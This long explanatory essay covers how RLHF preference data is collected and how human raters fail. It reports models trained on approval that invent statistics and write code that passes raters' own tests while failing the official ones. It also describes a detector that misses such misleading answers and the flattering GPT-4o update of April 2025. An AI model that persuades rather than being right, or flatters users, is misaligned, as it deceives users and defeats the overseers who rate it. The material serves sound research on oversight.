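Most developers of leading models have published much less about their preference data. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' published practices, quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper to explain how a company filtered its human preferences. Anthropic kept a comparison only if the rater's preference was stronger than the weakest option on the rating scale, and weighted the remaining comparisons equally.

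Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences, OpenAI discarded ties, and Meta kept near-ties but gave them a small margin. Because people agree more often on clear cases, a developer can raise its agreement rate by discarding close ones, even if its raters are no better. An agreement rate alone is therefore weak evidence of the quality of a company's raters. The InstructGPT and Llama 2 papers also cannot show who rates the assistants of 2026 or how well they do it.

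### What 73% agreement can mean

Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, and that two raters each find it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

The solution above one half is p ≈ 0.84. So if two raters agree 73% of the time, each is right about 84% of the time. If three raters vote, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

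p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.93

Voting cuts the error rate from 16% to 7% but triples the price. A buyer can save some of this by asking two people first and paying for a third only when they disagree. That happens 27% of the time, so each item needs an average of 2.27 judgements, and the final answer is always the same as in a vote of three. With a budget of 1,000 judgements, the choices are:

| How the buyer spends 1,000 judgements | Items labelled | Right | Wrong |
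|---|---|---|---|
| One rater per item | 1,000 | 840 | 160 |
| Three raters per item | 333 | 310 | 23 |
| Third rater only after a disagreement | 440 | 410 | 30 |

For training data, it is often better to buy one rating for each of many items than several ratings for each of fewer items. A reward model can average out random mistakes across similar comparisons, and it benefits from more varied examples. Extra ratings per item are more valuable in a test, where each wrong label distorts the result. OpenAI had only one person judge most of its training comparisons because of cost, while Meta paid for three raters per item when it compared finished assistants.

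Mistakes in the labels also limit a reward model's measured accuracy. In this example, a reward model that always picked the better answer would match the rater's choice only 84% of the time. The raters' inconsistency may therefore explain some of the low scores for Meta's reward models.

### When more votes make things worse

The calculation assumes that raters make different mistakes. Suppose instead that an answer is wrong but sounds so authoritative that 70% of raters prefer it. One rater chooses correctly 30% of the time, but a majority of three does so only

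0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 ≈ 0.22

or 22% of the time. With more voters, the wrong answer becomes almost certain to win. Agreement gives no warning, because it rises as the bias gets stronger and reaches 100% when everyone makes the same mistake.

The assumption that every item has a right answer can also fail. Suppose that 84% of people like short replies, 16% like long ones, and nobody ever makes a mistake. Two people picked at random would agree 73% of the time, as in the first example. A majority vote of three would favour the short reply 93% of the time. Voting would remove more than half of the minority's labels as though they were errors, and the reward model would learn that almost everyone likes short replies.

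An agreement rate can't distinguish random mistakes from firm tastes or firm misconceptions. Showing raters the same pair again a week later would help a little, because people who make random mistakes contradict themselves, while people with firm tastes or misconceptions answer consistently. To tell tastes from misconceptions, the buyer also needs some items whose right answer is known.

OpenAI suggested that when a text mainly affects a minority group, the preferences of raters from that group should perhaps count for more. But a developer that pays for only one rating per item can't see where its raters disagree, so it doesn't know where it needs to make this adjustment.

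Agreement among people is similar in more recent work. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% on 300 comparisons, with ties allowed. The language models it tested as raters agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, which could reflect accuracy or a shared bias.

### What raters reward besides accuracy

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how well a single quality score reflects factual accuracy. They recruited native English speakers with perfect approval records through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. One group rated the overall quality of answers from 1 to 5, by whatever standards they thought important. A different group checked the same answers for ten kinds of error, such as false statements, repetition and refusing a reasonable request.

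Refusals lowered the overall score most. Factual errors, and errors in repeating information from the request, had much smaller effects. This fits the effort involved, since a refusal is obvious at a glance, while checking a fact may take several minutes. Raters also agreed more about refusals (0.94 on a chance-corrected scale) than about factual errors (0.64).

To check whether raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers to other questions. Raters scored these lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, even though they were told to judge facts regardless of the question. The researchers suspect that raters form a general impression first and let it influence their judgement of each kind of error, a bias that attention checks would not detect.

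In a second experiment, hidden instructions made models answer in a cautious or an authoritative tone, and in simple or complex language. Perceived quality correlated with how assertive an answer seemed (0.68) and how complex it seemed (0.53), where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlations alone don't show that tone caused the higher scores, since good answers may also tend to sound assertive.

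The error counts are stronger evidence. Hosking and colleagues carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and compared the results with the crowd's. The crowd missed factual errors in general, and more of them when the answer was assertive. Cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowd thought they contained more. This comparison left out refusals, which were much more common with the cautious tone. Its main weakness is that the "experts" were the researchers themselves, who had predicted that assertiveness would mislead people.

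They also found that a version of Llama 2 trained with RLHF sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated as equally good. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF encourages assertiveness. "Preliminary" is fair, because Llama 2 differed from the other models in many ways besides its training on preferences.

Length seems to matter less than tone. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that preferred answers are slightly longer on average and slightly more positive in tone. It describes the length bias as consistent but modest, and length alone could not reliably separate preferred answers from rejected ones. Longer answers may also contain more useful information, so part of the difference may not be bias.

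A modest bias in the data can have a large effect on the assistant. Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the longer answer gets a reward about 0.2 higher. Making an answer longer is much easier than making it more accurate, so a policy that maximises reward will lengthen its answers whenever it can gain the extra 0.2.

People other than paid crowd workers have these habits too. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. It warns that voters may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting. They may also give too much weight to the opening of an answer, or vote against a chatbot because it is slow. The paper notes that many such effects come from ordinary human judgement and are hard to remove while collecting votes.

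Instructions can shift these biases, but the developer has to judge how far to shift them. Hosking and colleagues let raters use their own standards, and the raters favoured assertive answers. OpenAI told its raters to reward humility, and its assistant hedged even on a simple question about a pumpkin. These errors don't depend on training that teaches a model to deceive its raters, but such training can make them considerably worse.

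### Raters who ask a chatbot

Crowd workers can save time by having a chatbot do the task for them. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) tested for this on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, by paying people to summarise abstracts of medical papers. The researchers trained a classifier on summaries known to come from either people or a language model, and combined it with a record of the workers' keystrokes. They estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries.

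A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated that about 30% of workers used a language model when the instructions didn't mention them. Asking workers not to use one, and making it harder by disabling copy and paste, for example, cut this by about half. Summaries written with a model's help were good but resembled one another. When the researchers asked people not to use a model, their summaries contained fewer of the keywords that carried essential information. A buyer who wants the best summary may therefore prefer workers who cheat, but their answers are not reliable evidence of what people think.

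In both experiments, people had to write text. Cheating would be harder to detect when raters compare two answers, because a rater who asks a chatbot which is better submits only a click, and a classifier has no text to examine. Disabling copy and paste would still slow this kind of cheating.

It would also undermine voting. Suppose that 30% of raters passed their comparisons to the same chatbot. The chance that at least two out of three raters did so would be

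3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 0.22

The chatbot's answers would then make up the majority in roughly one vote in five, and the buyer would have paid three people to get the chatbot's opinion.

The real rate for comparisons could be much higher or lower, and the 2023 estimates for writing are old by the standards of this technology. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of 120 people about collecting data from crowds, notes that little is known about how and when crowd workers use language models, or how this varies by platform and task. Many respondents no longer trusted crowdsourcing as a quick source of data, but still thought it useful for jobs such as producing short texts or checking other work, if the pay was adequate and the task meaningful.

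### From crowd workers to specialists

For the first stage of training its chat model, Meta had people write 27,540 example prompts and answers. When it compared 180 human-written answers with answers from the model trained on these examples, the model's were often just as good. Meta concluded that it could move more of its annotation effort from writing answers to comparing them. As models improve further, comparing answers also becomes hard for people without special knowledge.

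Data firms have moved towards recruiting people with that knowledge. Surge AI, founded in San Francisco in 2020, originally worked on search, recommendations and content moderation. It now focuses on data for training and testing language models, especially in fields such as medicine, law and the sciences. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024. By 2025 it had about 110 employees, and more than a million labellers had worked for it under contract.

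The price of a judgement has risen along with the difficulty. Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a newsletter post about the model, estimates that Meta's preference data would have cost about $25 million at market rates:

$25,000,000 / 1,418,091 comparisons ≈ $17.60 per comparison

Christiano and colleagues priced 5,000 comparisons of robot and game clips at $36, or less than one cent each. The Llama 2 figure of $17.60 per comparison is roughly 2,400 times higher. The $36 covers only minimum-wage pay, while the Llama 2 figure is a market price that also includes the data firm's costs and profit. Meta's raters also wrote the prompts and read much more. At that higher price, asking people for fewer comparisons would still save a lot of money.

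Smaller projects pay less in total, but Lambert still estimates that getting the most out of human data costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. The buyer also has to write very detailed instructions and usually explain them to a data firm, which passes them on to the raters. Meta found that the choice of supplier could markedly affect how well the resulting model performed. Buyers have to book raters for mathematics and coding weeks ahead, so the raters may be comparing answers from a version of the model that the developer has already replaced.

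Whether a specialist is worth the money depends on how often general raters get the item right. Suppose a specialist costs five times as much as a general rater and is right 95% of the time. On items where general raters are right 84% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 93% of the time, for three-fifths of the specialist's price. On a difficult technical question, general raters might be right only 55% of the time. It would then take more than 200 votes to reach 93%, even if all their mistakes were independent, and if they were only guessing, adding votes would not help.

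Hosking and colleagues found more factual errors than the crowd did, but they were also checking carefully, so some of the difference may come from time and effort that a better-paid general rater could have supplied, rather than from expertise. Specialists also don't settle differences of taste, and a small group of them can share the habits of one profession. A developer could save money by sending them only the questions that need their knowledge and asking a more varied group about tone or length. But someone first has to recognise those questions, and an answer that sounds plausible to a general rater may still need an expert to check it.

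### Pay, haste and unpleasant material

Raters who are paid per item can earn much more by rushing. Suppose a rater earns $1 per comparison, and judging two answers by their style takes one minute while checking their facts takes five. The rater would earn $60 an hour by judging style and $12 by checking facts, and the click would look the same to the buyer. Getting a chatbot's verdict may take only seconds. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* suggests that workers have this motive for using language models, which let them produce more and so earn more.

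OpenAI generally told its raters to skip evaluations for which they lacked the expertise, but some raters used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they didn't speak. Raters who earn nothing for skipped items would have a stronger reason to guess.

The amount of bad data that poor conditions cause is much less certain. In the maze experiment, people judged moves less accurately when they had less time for each one, but that was a far simpler task than comparing answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* lists the effect of pay and working conditions on workers' use of language models as an open research question.

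In OpenAI's own survey of its raters, 17 of the 19 who responded agreed that their pay was fair, and none disagreed. All 19 said the instructions were clear, and six found the work repetitive. But the survey was voluntary, and raters who were unhappy or had already left may have been less likely to answer. OpenAI had also kept the team small so that it could communicate closely with people who were doing the work full-time. A data firm with a million people under contract would find this hard to copy. A proposed class action filed in California in May 2025 accuses Surge AI of misclassifying its raters as independent contractors rather than employees.

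Safety work exposes raters to unpleasant material because an assistant can only learn to refuse dangerous requests if someone makes them. Meta told its safety raters to write prompts that would provoke bad answers. Of the safety comparisons that Meta kept, both answers were unsafe in 35% and only the rejected answer was unsafe in another 18%, so raters read at least one unsafe answer in 53%. "Unsafe" included poor financial or medical advice as well as hateful or criminal content, so much of this material would not have been distressing. When it was, raters had a reason to rush the comparisons that teach an assistant what to refuse.

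## Raters persuaded by wrong answers

An honest, careful rater who can see all the relevant material can still approve a wrong answer because it is convincing. This differs from the case of the simulated hand, where the camera angle hid the mistake. Raters' preference for long, confident answers makes them easier to convince, but that alone doesn't mean that RLHF makes models fool people more often.

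In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether wrong answers persuade raters. They had people judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which.

### Three minutes for a long passage

In one task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage and argue for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words). The rater saw the passage, the question, both answers and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Three to five people working without a time limit had already decided the correct answers.

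In the other task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a hard puzzle. Each puzzle had an average of 34 official tests, and the program counted as correct if it passed all of them. The rater had ten minutes to judge the program and could write tests and run it on them.

The researchers hired 45 native English speakers through Upwork to judge the passages, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They kept 35 after a trial that removed inaccurate raters, especially those who agreed blindly with the model. For the programs, they kept 10 of 20 recruits, students with Python experience, after removing people who were careless or had apparently asked ChatGPT. Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on a passage and $1.50 for a wrong one. For a fully confident verdict on a program, they earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong. These raters had more reason to be careful than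 raters who earn the same amount for every verdict.

People judged answers only in the final test. During training, as usual in RLHF, an automatic substitute supplied the reward. For the passages, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest official tests and 0 to any other. This rule predicted a rater's verdict almost as well as another rater's verdict did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), and better than the program's actual correctness (0.49).

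| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The false-positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% a rater would get by tossing a coin.

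A rise in false positives makes approval less informative. Suppose a third of the programs are correct and raters approve 80% of the correct ones. About 43% of the approved programs would be wrong at the false-positive rate from before training, and about 54% would be wrong at the rate from after training.

The raters put in at least as much effort after the model's training as before. They used the full three minutes on passages both times, and on programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so the result wasn't driven by a few gullible people. The evidence for programs is weaker because it comes from ten people and only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049).

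### What the wrong answers looked like

The model invented evidence for its wrong answers even before RLHF, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. After RLHF, raters found the invented evidence more convincing. On a question about open-access publishing, the model backed the wrong answer with made-up statistics, and a rater cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The model also quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so a rater who checked the quotations would find them there.

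Training also made the model's arguments more consistent. Before training, an argument might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other, which revealed the mistake. After training, the arguments supported the same answer throughout, and their reasoning errors were subtler.

Wrong programs changed in similar ways. Before training, they typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but after training some passed all three to five of the rater's tests. In one example, the later program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one, but it passed every test the rater wrote. The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled branching, so raters gave up following the logic and relied on their tests. They also contained fewer of the errors that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a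 list.

### How training selects for persuasion

No one has to ask for this behavior, because the reward encourages it. A program that passes the two simplest tests gets full reward even if it fails the other 32, and a program that fails one of those two gets nothing even if it passes the other 33. Training makes the rewarded kind of program more common, and raters who also write two or three simple tests then approve it.

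For written arguments, suppose that a model's wrong answers come in two styles. Raters accept 30% of the plain ones and 70% of the persuasive ones, and at first only one wrong answer in ten is persuasive. The false-positive rate is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 34%. If approval is the reward, and training finds the best balance between reward and the penalty for straying from the starting model, then

new odds of the persuasive style = old odds × e^(difference in approval / β)

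where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is e^(0.4/0.1) = e⁴, or about 55. The odds go from 1:9 to about 55:9, so 86% of the wrong answers are now persuasive and the false-positive rate is 64%. The model need not be wrong any more often than before, and the raters haven't changed. Nor does the model need any representation of the answer as false, because the reward selects whatever raters accept.

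To test how much the reward mattered, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and the false-positive rate rose much less. On questions about the passages, their arguments were generally unconvincing because training had not rewarded argument quality, and raters tended to answer "unsure".

The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified wrong programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF. A method that catches deliberately trained deception may therefore miss misleading answers that arise from RLHF.

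### Stories cut short

Wen and colleagues presented their results as the outcome of ordinary RLHF, but that claim is now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on the paper's code, and they describe what they found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for ICLR, the conference that published the original paper.

During training, the code cut the text given to the model to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, it judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward models didn't receive the passage, so they had no basis for scoring correct answers higher, even when the model could find them, which was seldom. When the critics reran the Chatbot Arena setting unchanged, the trained model gave the same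 letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer model that could read them, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning step but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains most of the failure to improve, but the choice of model or the reasoning step also made a difference.

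Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information by design, because real raters can't check long articles either. That defence is stronger for the reward model than for the model answering the questions. A developer has no reason to withhold a passage from a system that is supposed to answer questions about it, and raters in the final test could at least consult the passage.

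Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study, so the measured false-positive rates still hold for those raters and models. The programming task had a milder version of the fault, because the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged the dense, unreadable programs that raters struggled with, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect.

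The remaining conclusion, narrower than the paper's title, is that training on approval teaches a model to persuade when it can gain more reward by sounding right than by being right. In the original passage task, the researchers had cut off the text, which made it nearly impossible for the model to be right. With the full text available, the model earned more reward and also became more accurate. Developers of chat assistants can avoid cutting off the text, but some questions will still be too hard for both the model and the rater, and the same imbalance arises naturally there.

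The time limit also matters. At 240 words a minute, reading an average passage takes about 15 minutes, so a rater with three minutes could read about a fifth of it and had to rely on the model's argument for the rest. On programs, raters used more than nine of their ten minutes. Wen and colleagues did not vary the raters' time or skill, so nobody knows how much of the rise would remain if raters had an hour per item or were experts. Their models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters. A larger model might give fewer wrong answers, but it might also argue for them more persuasively.

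### Without a time limit

Giving raters more time doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked raters to find as many faults as they could in short summaries of passages of up to 3,840 tokens. The raters could take as long as they liked, and were instructed to spend enough time to cover every possible criticism at least nine times out of ten, but to read only as much of the passage as they needed.

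When another person had planted a flaw in a summary and tried to hide it, raters found it only 27% of the time. Casper and colleagues describe these flaws as errors in a model's summaries, but people wrote them. Raters found something to criticise in model-written summaries 54% of the time.

Saunders and colleagues then showed raters eight model-written criticisms, which the raters could adopt with a click, edit or ignore. Raters now found the planted flaw 45% of the time and found fault with 78% of the model's summaries. Many of the summaries they had passed as perfect therefore had faults that they recognised once they read the criticisms.

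Another explanation is that the model's help led raters to make false criticisms. To test this, the people who had planted the flaws judged whether each criticism was valid. They accepted 71% of the criticisms written with help and 73% of those written without it, so help produced more criticisms of about the same quality. Even so, raters with help and unlimited time missed more than half of the planted flaws.

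### CriticGPT

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find faults in ChatGPT's code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how they dealt with the problem that raters who can't spot the bugs in a program also can't tell a good critique of it from a bad one.

To address this, the researchers had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractor described each bug as though they had found it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts. The same contractor then rated several critiques of the altered program, knowing at least one real bug that a good critique should mention. The rest of the procedure was ordinary RLHF, with the contractors' ratings as the human feedback.

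McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with experienced contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per critique. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs, and raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The researchers attributed the gap mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to their unfamiliarity with particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of some of the bugs.

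CriticGPT was trained on inserted bugs, so testing it on inserted bugs gives it an advantage. On programs with natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. A person had already caught each of these bugs, so all of them were bugs that people can find. McAleese and colleagues also note that CriticGPT learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

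CriticGPT invented bugs much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Longer critiques caught more real bugs and also contained more false ones. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest

reward-model score + bonus × number of comments

A larger bonus produces longer, more thorough critiques but also more false alarms. The researchers didn't know which setting would be best for training an assistant.

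Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. According to OpenAI, these joint critiques were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone and contained fewer invented problems than those CriticGPT wrote alone. Raters preferred the joint critiques to unaided human ones 60% of the time, but they preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to unaided human ones at least as often.

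McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had marked "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. The comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers it had already flagged. False critiques may also have persuaded some of the second raters.

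In a stricter test, contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two programs correctly solved a hard programming contest problem, without running the code. An early critic's comments made no significant difference. The researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to get correct solutions to these problems, while the critic had one attempt at finding the bug in the incorrect program. In describing a later code reviewer that can search the whole project and run code, OpenAI says CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for deployment.

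### Letting models argue

A critic gives the rater only one side of the case. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers in front of a judge. Debate should help if lies are easier to expose than to defend, because a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone could still understand it when the opposing model points it out. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model that argues for one answer.

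*FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained debaters only to be persuasive, without telling them which answers were right. The debates still helped human judges identify the correct answer.

How useful debate looks depends heavily on what it is compared with. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that earlier experiments favouring debate compared it with consultants who argued for the correct answer only half the time. A judge who simply asks a good model gets the right answer far more often than that. The paper's two studies with human judges compared assisted groups with people who could consult a model freely, and found no overall advantage for assistance. The paper reports no known published test in which any such method had beaten free consultation of a modern frontier model by human judges. Improving on free consultation is difficult partly because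 a highly accurate model leaves little room for improvement, and partly because people tend to favour evidence for what they already believe.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounts for those beliefs by recording what judges think before the debate. Human judges went from 41.3% to 57.6% correct, a rise unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028), though they were still wrong more than four times in ten. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that difference has a p-value of 1.0, so it isn't evidence of a benefit. The result doesn't contradict *Confirmation bias* because it compares judges with their own earlier opinions, while the judges in *Confirmation bias* had a model to consult.

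In the same paper, debate had mixed results when models were the judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues. Debate did best of the four for a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but the success rate fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger.

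### What help costs

Help can save the rater from finding a fault, but the rater still has to check whether the fault is real. The contractors took 50 minutes to write a critique without help. At that pace, writing one for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 reward-model prompts would take 27,500 hours, ten times as long as making a five-minute comparison for each.

Reading a model's critique is much quicker. In the larger of the two datasets that OpenAI used to train CriticGPT, model critiques averaged 310 tokens, which take about a minute to read. Over 33,000 prompts, that adds 550 hours. But a typical CriticGPT critique made four comments. If checking each comment took two minutes, that would add another 4,400 hours, and raters would spend some of that time on bugs that don't exist. Raters could save this time by not checking the comments, but they would then be relying on the critic to be right.

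In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, raters who had help took only slightly longer per task, mainly because they had more criticisms to write. The help was worth the extra time, but this was with summaries at most a paragraph long and many criticisms that were easy to confirm.

Debates take longer to read. If two models each write 300 words in each of three rounds, the judge has to read 1,800 words, which takes seven or eight minutes, not counting any time spent checking. Wen's raters had three minutes per passage, so they couldn't have finished reading a debate of that length.

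### A critic can learn to persuade too

OpenAI trained CriticGPT on contractors' ratings, so training could reward it for misleading raters, just as it could reward the models it criticised. A comment that sounds expert and describes a serious bug may get a high rating even if the bug doesn't exist, especially when the claim is obscure. Training then makes such comments more common.

Inserting bugs only partly guards against this. Because the contractor planted the bug, they can reliably tell whether a critique mentions it. When McAleese and colleagues left out the data with inserted bugs, the critics were much worse. The researchers suspect that contractors disagreed more about critiques when they had no known bug to look for. But even with an inserted bug, the contractor doesn't know in advance whether a critique's other comments are right, and has to judge them by checking or by how plausible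 they sound.

Voting is also less reliable when raters share a critic, as it is when they share a chatbot, because several of them may believe the same false comment. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones, which could make RLHF less effective.

Saunders and colleagues avoided some of this pressure by training their critic to imitate human criticisms, without reinforcement learning. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise improved faster than the difficulty grew. The researchers didn't know whether this would continue if they trained both skills with reinforcement learning. They also found that models could often detect that a summary was flawed without being able to name the flaw, which does little to help a rater who needs to see it.

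Debate can help protect judges from being misled, because each model can win by exposing the other's deceptive arguments. This works only if the judge can follow the rebuttal and is willing to change their mind.

The most important test would be to train one assistant on ratings made with a critic's help and another on ratings made without it, and see which writes better code. McAleese and colleagues considered this the ideal evaluation but too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better assistant.

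## User ratings and the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

Critics and debates make each human judgement slower and more expensive. A company with a popular chatbot can also collect judgements for almost nothing, by letting users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button next to an answer. They rate answers to their own questions, and nobody has trained them, paid them or asked them to check anything.

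In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after training it partly on user ratings. The updated model flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### Why companies want user ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists the advantages of user feedback before discussing its dangers. The feedback is free to the company and can keep arriving as long as people use the product. Satisfied users are good for business, and their ratings could help an assistant adapt to individual tastes. The ratings also come from real use, whereas paid raters often judge answers to questions they don't care about.

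Even if few people rate answers, the total can be large. In a chat tool for software developers, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found ratings on about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update. If each received ten answers a week and rated 0.6% of them (both figures are guesses), OpenAI would collect 30 million ratings a week. Meta, by contrast, paid for 1.4 million comparisons over 14 weeks when it built Llama 2.

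A thumbs-up carries less information than a comparison, because the user hasn't seen another answer to the same question. Ratings also come only from users who choose to give them. *Constraining Participation* (2024) reports a survey of 526 ChatGPT users. Of the 78 who explained why they didn't rate answers, 27 didn't know they could, and 21 lacked the time or interest.

This kind of self-selection can distort the result. Suppose 70% of users like an answer, but 1% of them rate it, compared with 3% of those who dislike it. Then only 44% of the ratings will be positive, and collecting more won't bring the figure closer to 70%.

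Developers can also look at what people write next, such as a complaint about the previous answer. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) describes extracting more than 170,000 such reactions from real chats and using them to train models. In the developer tool, this approach could cover about two-thirds of conversations. But strongly negative messages outnumbered strongly positive ones by about seven to one, so written reactions are also skewed. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes them as helpful for understanding users but noisy as training data.

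### Four days in April

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

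The update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which check a model on prepared questions before release. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that staff called this version HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

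OpenAI also has experienced staff try out each model by hand. Some of them thought that HH felt slightly off, but OpenAI maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Perhaps the discussion never became a formal finding. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but its launch process didn't test for it. OpenAI gave the good metrics more weight than a few people's unease and released the update.

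OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users quickly complained about absurd praise. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, the company tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

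The restored version, from late March, also had the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the March version among them. They report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

### What OpenAI knew and what it supposed

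OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer post of 2 May was more careful about causes:

| Claim in the May post | How firmly OpenAI made it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward signal from thumbs ratings | Stated as fact |
| Offline tests and the A/B test looked good, and no launch test tracked sycophancy | Stated as fact |
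| The separate changes may each have contributed once combined | "Early assessment" |
| Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check | A belief |
| User ratings amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Memory can make sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

OpenAI could have measured the effect of the ratings by training the same model again without them, but neither post reports such a test or the weights of the different signals. Hill and Valentino-DeVries state more firmly that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to placing too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. Their account fits the May post but also gives no measurements.

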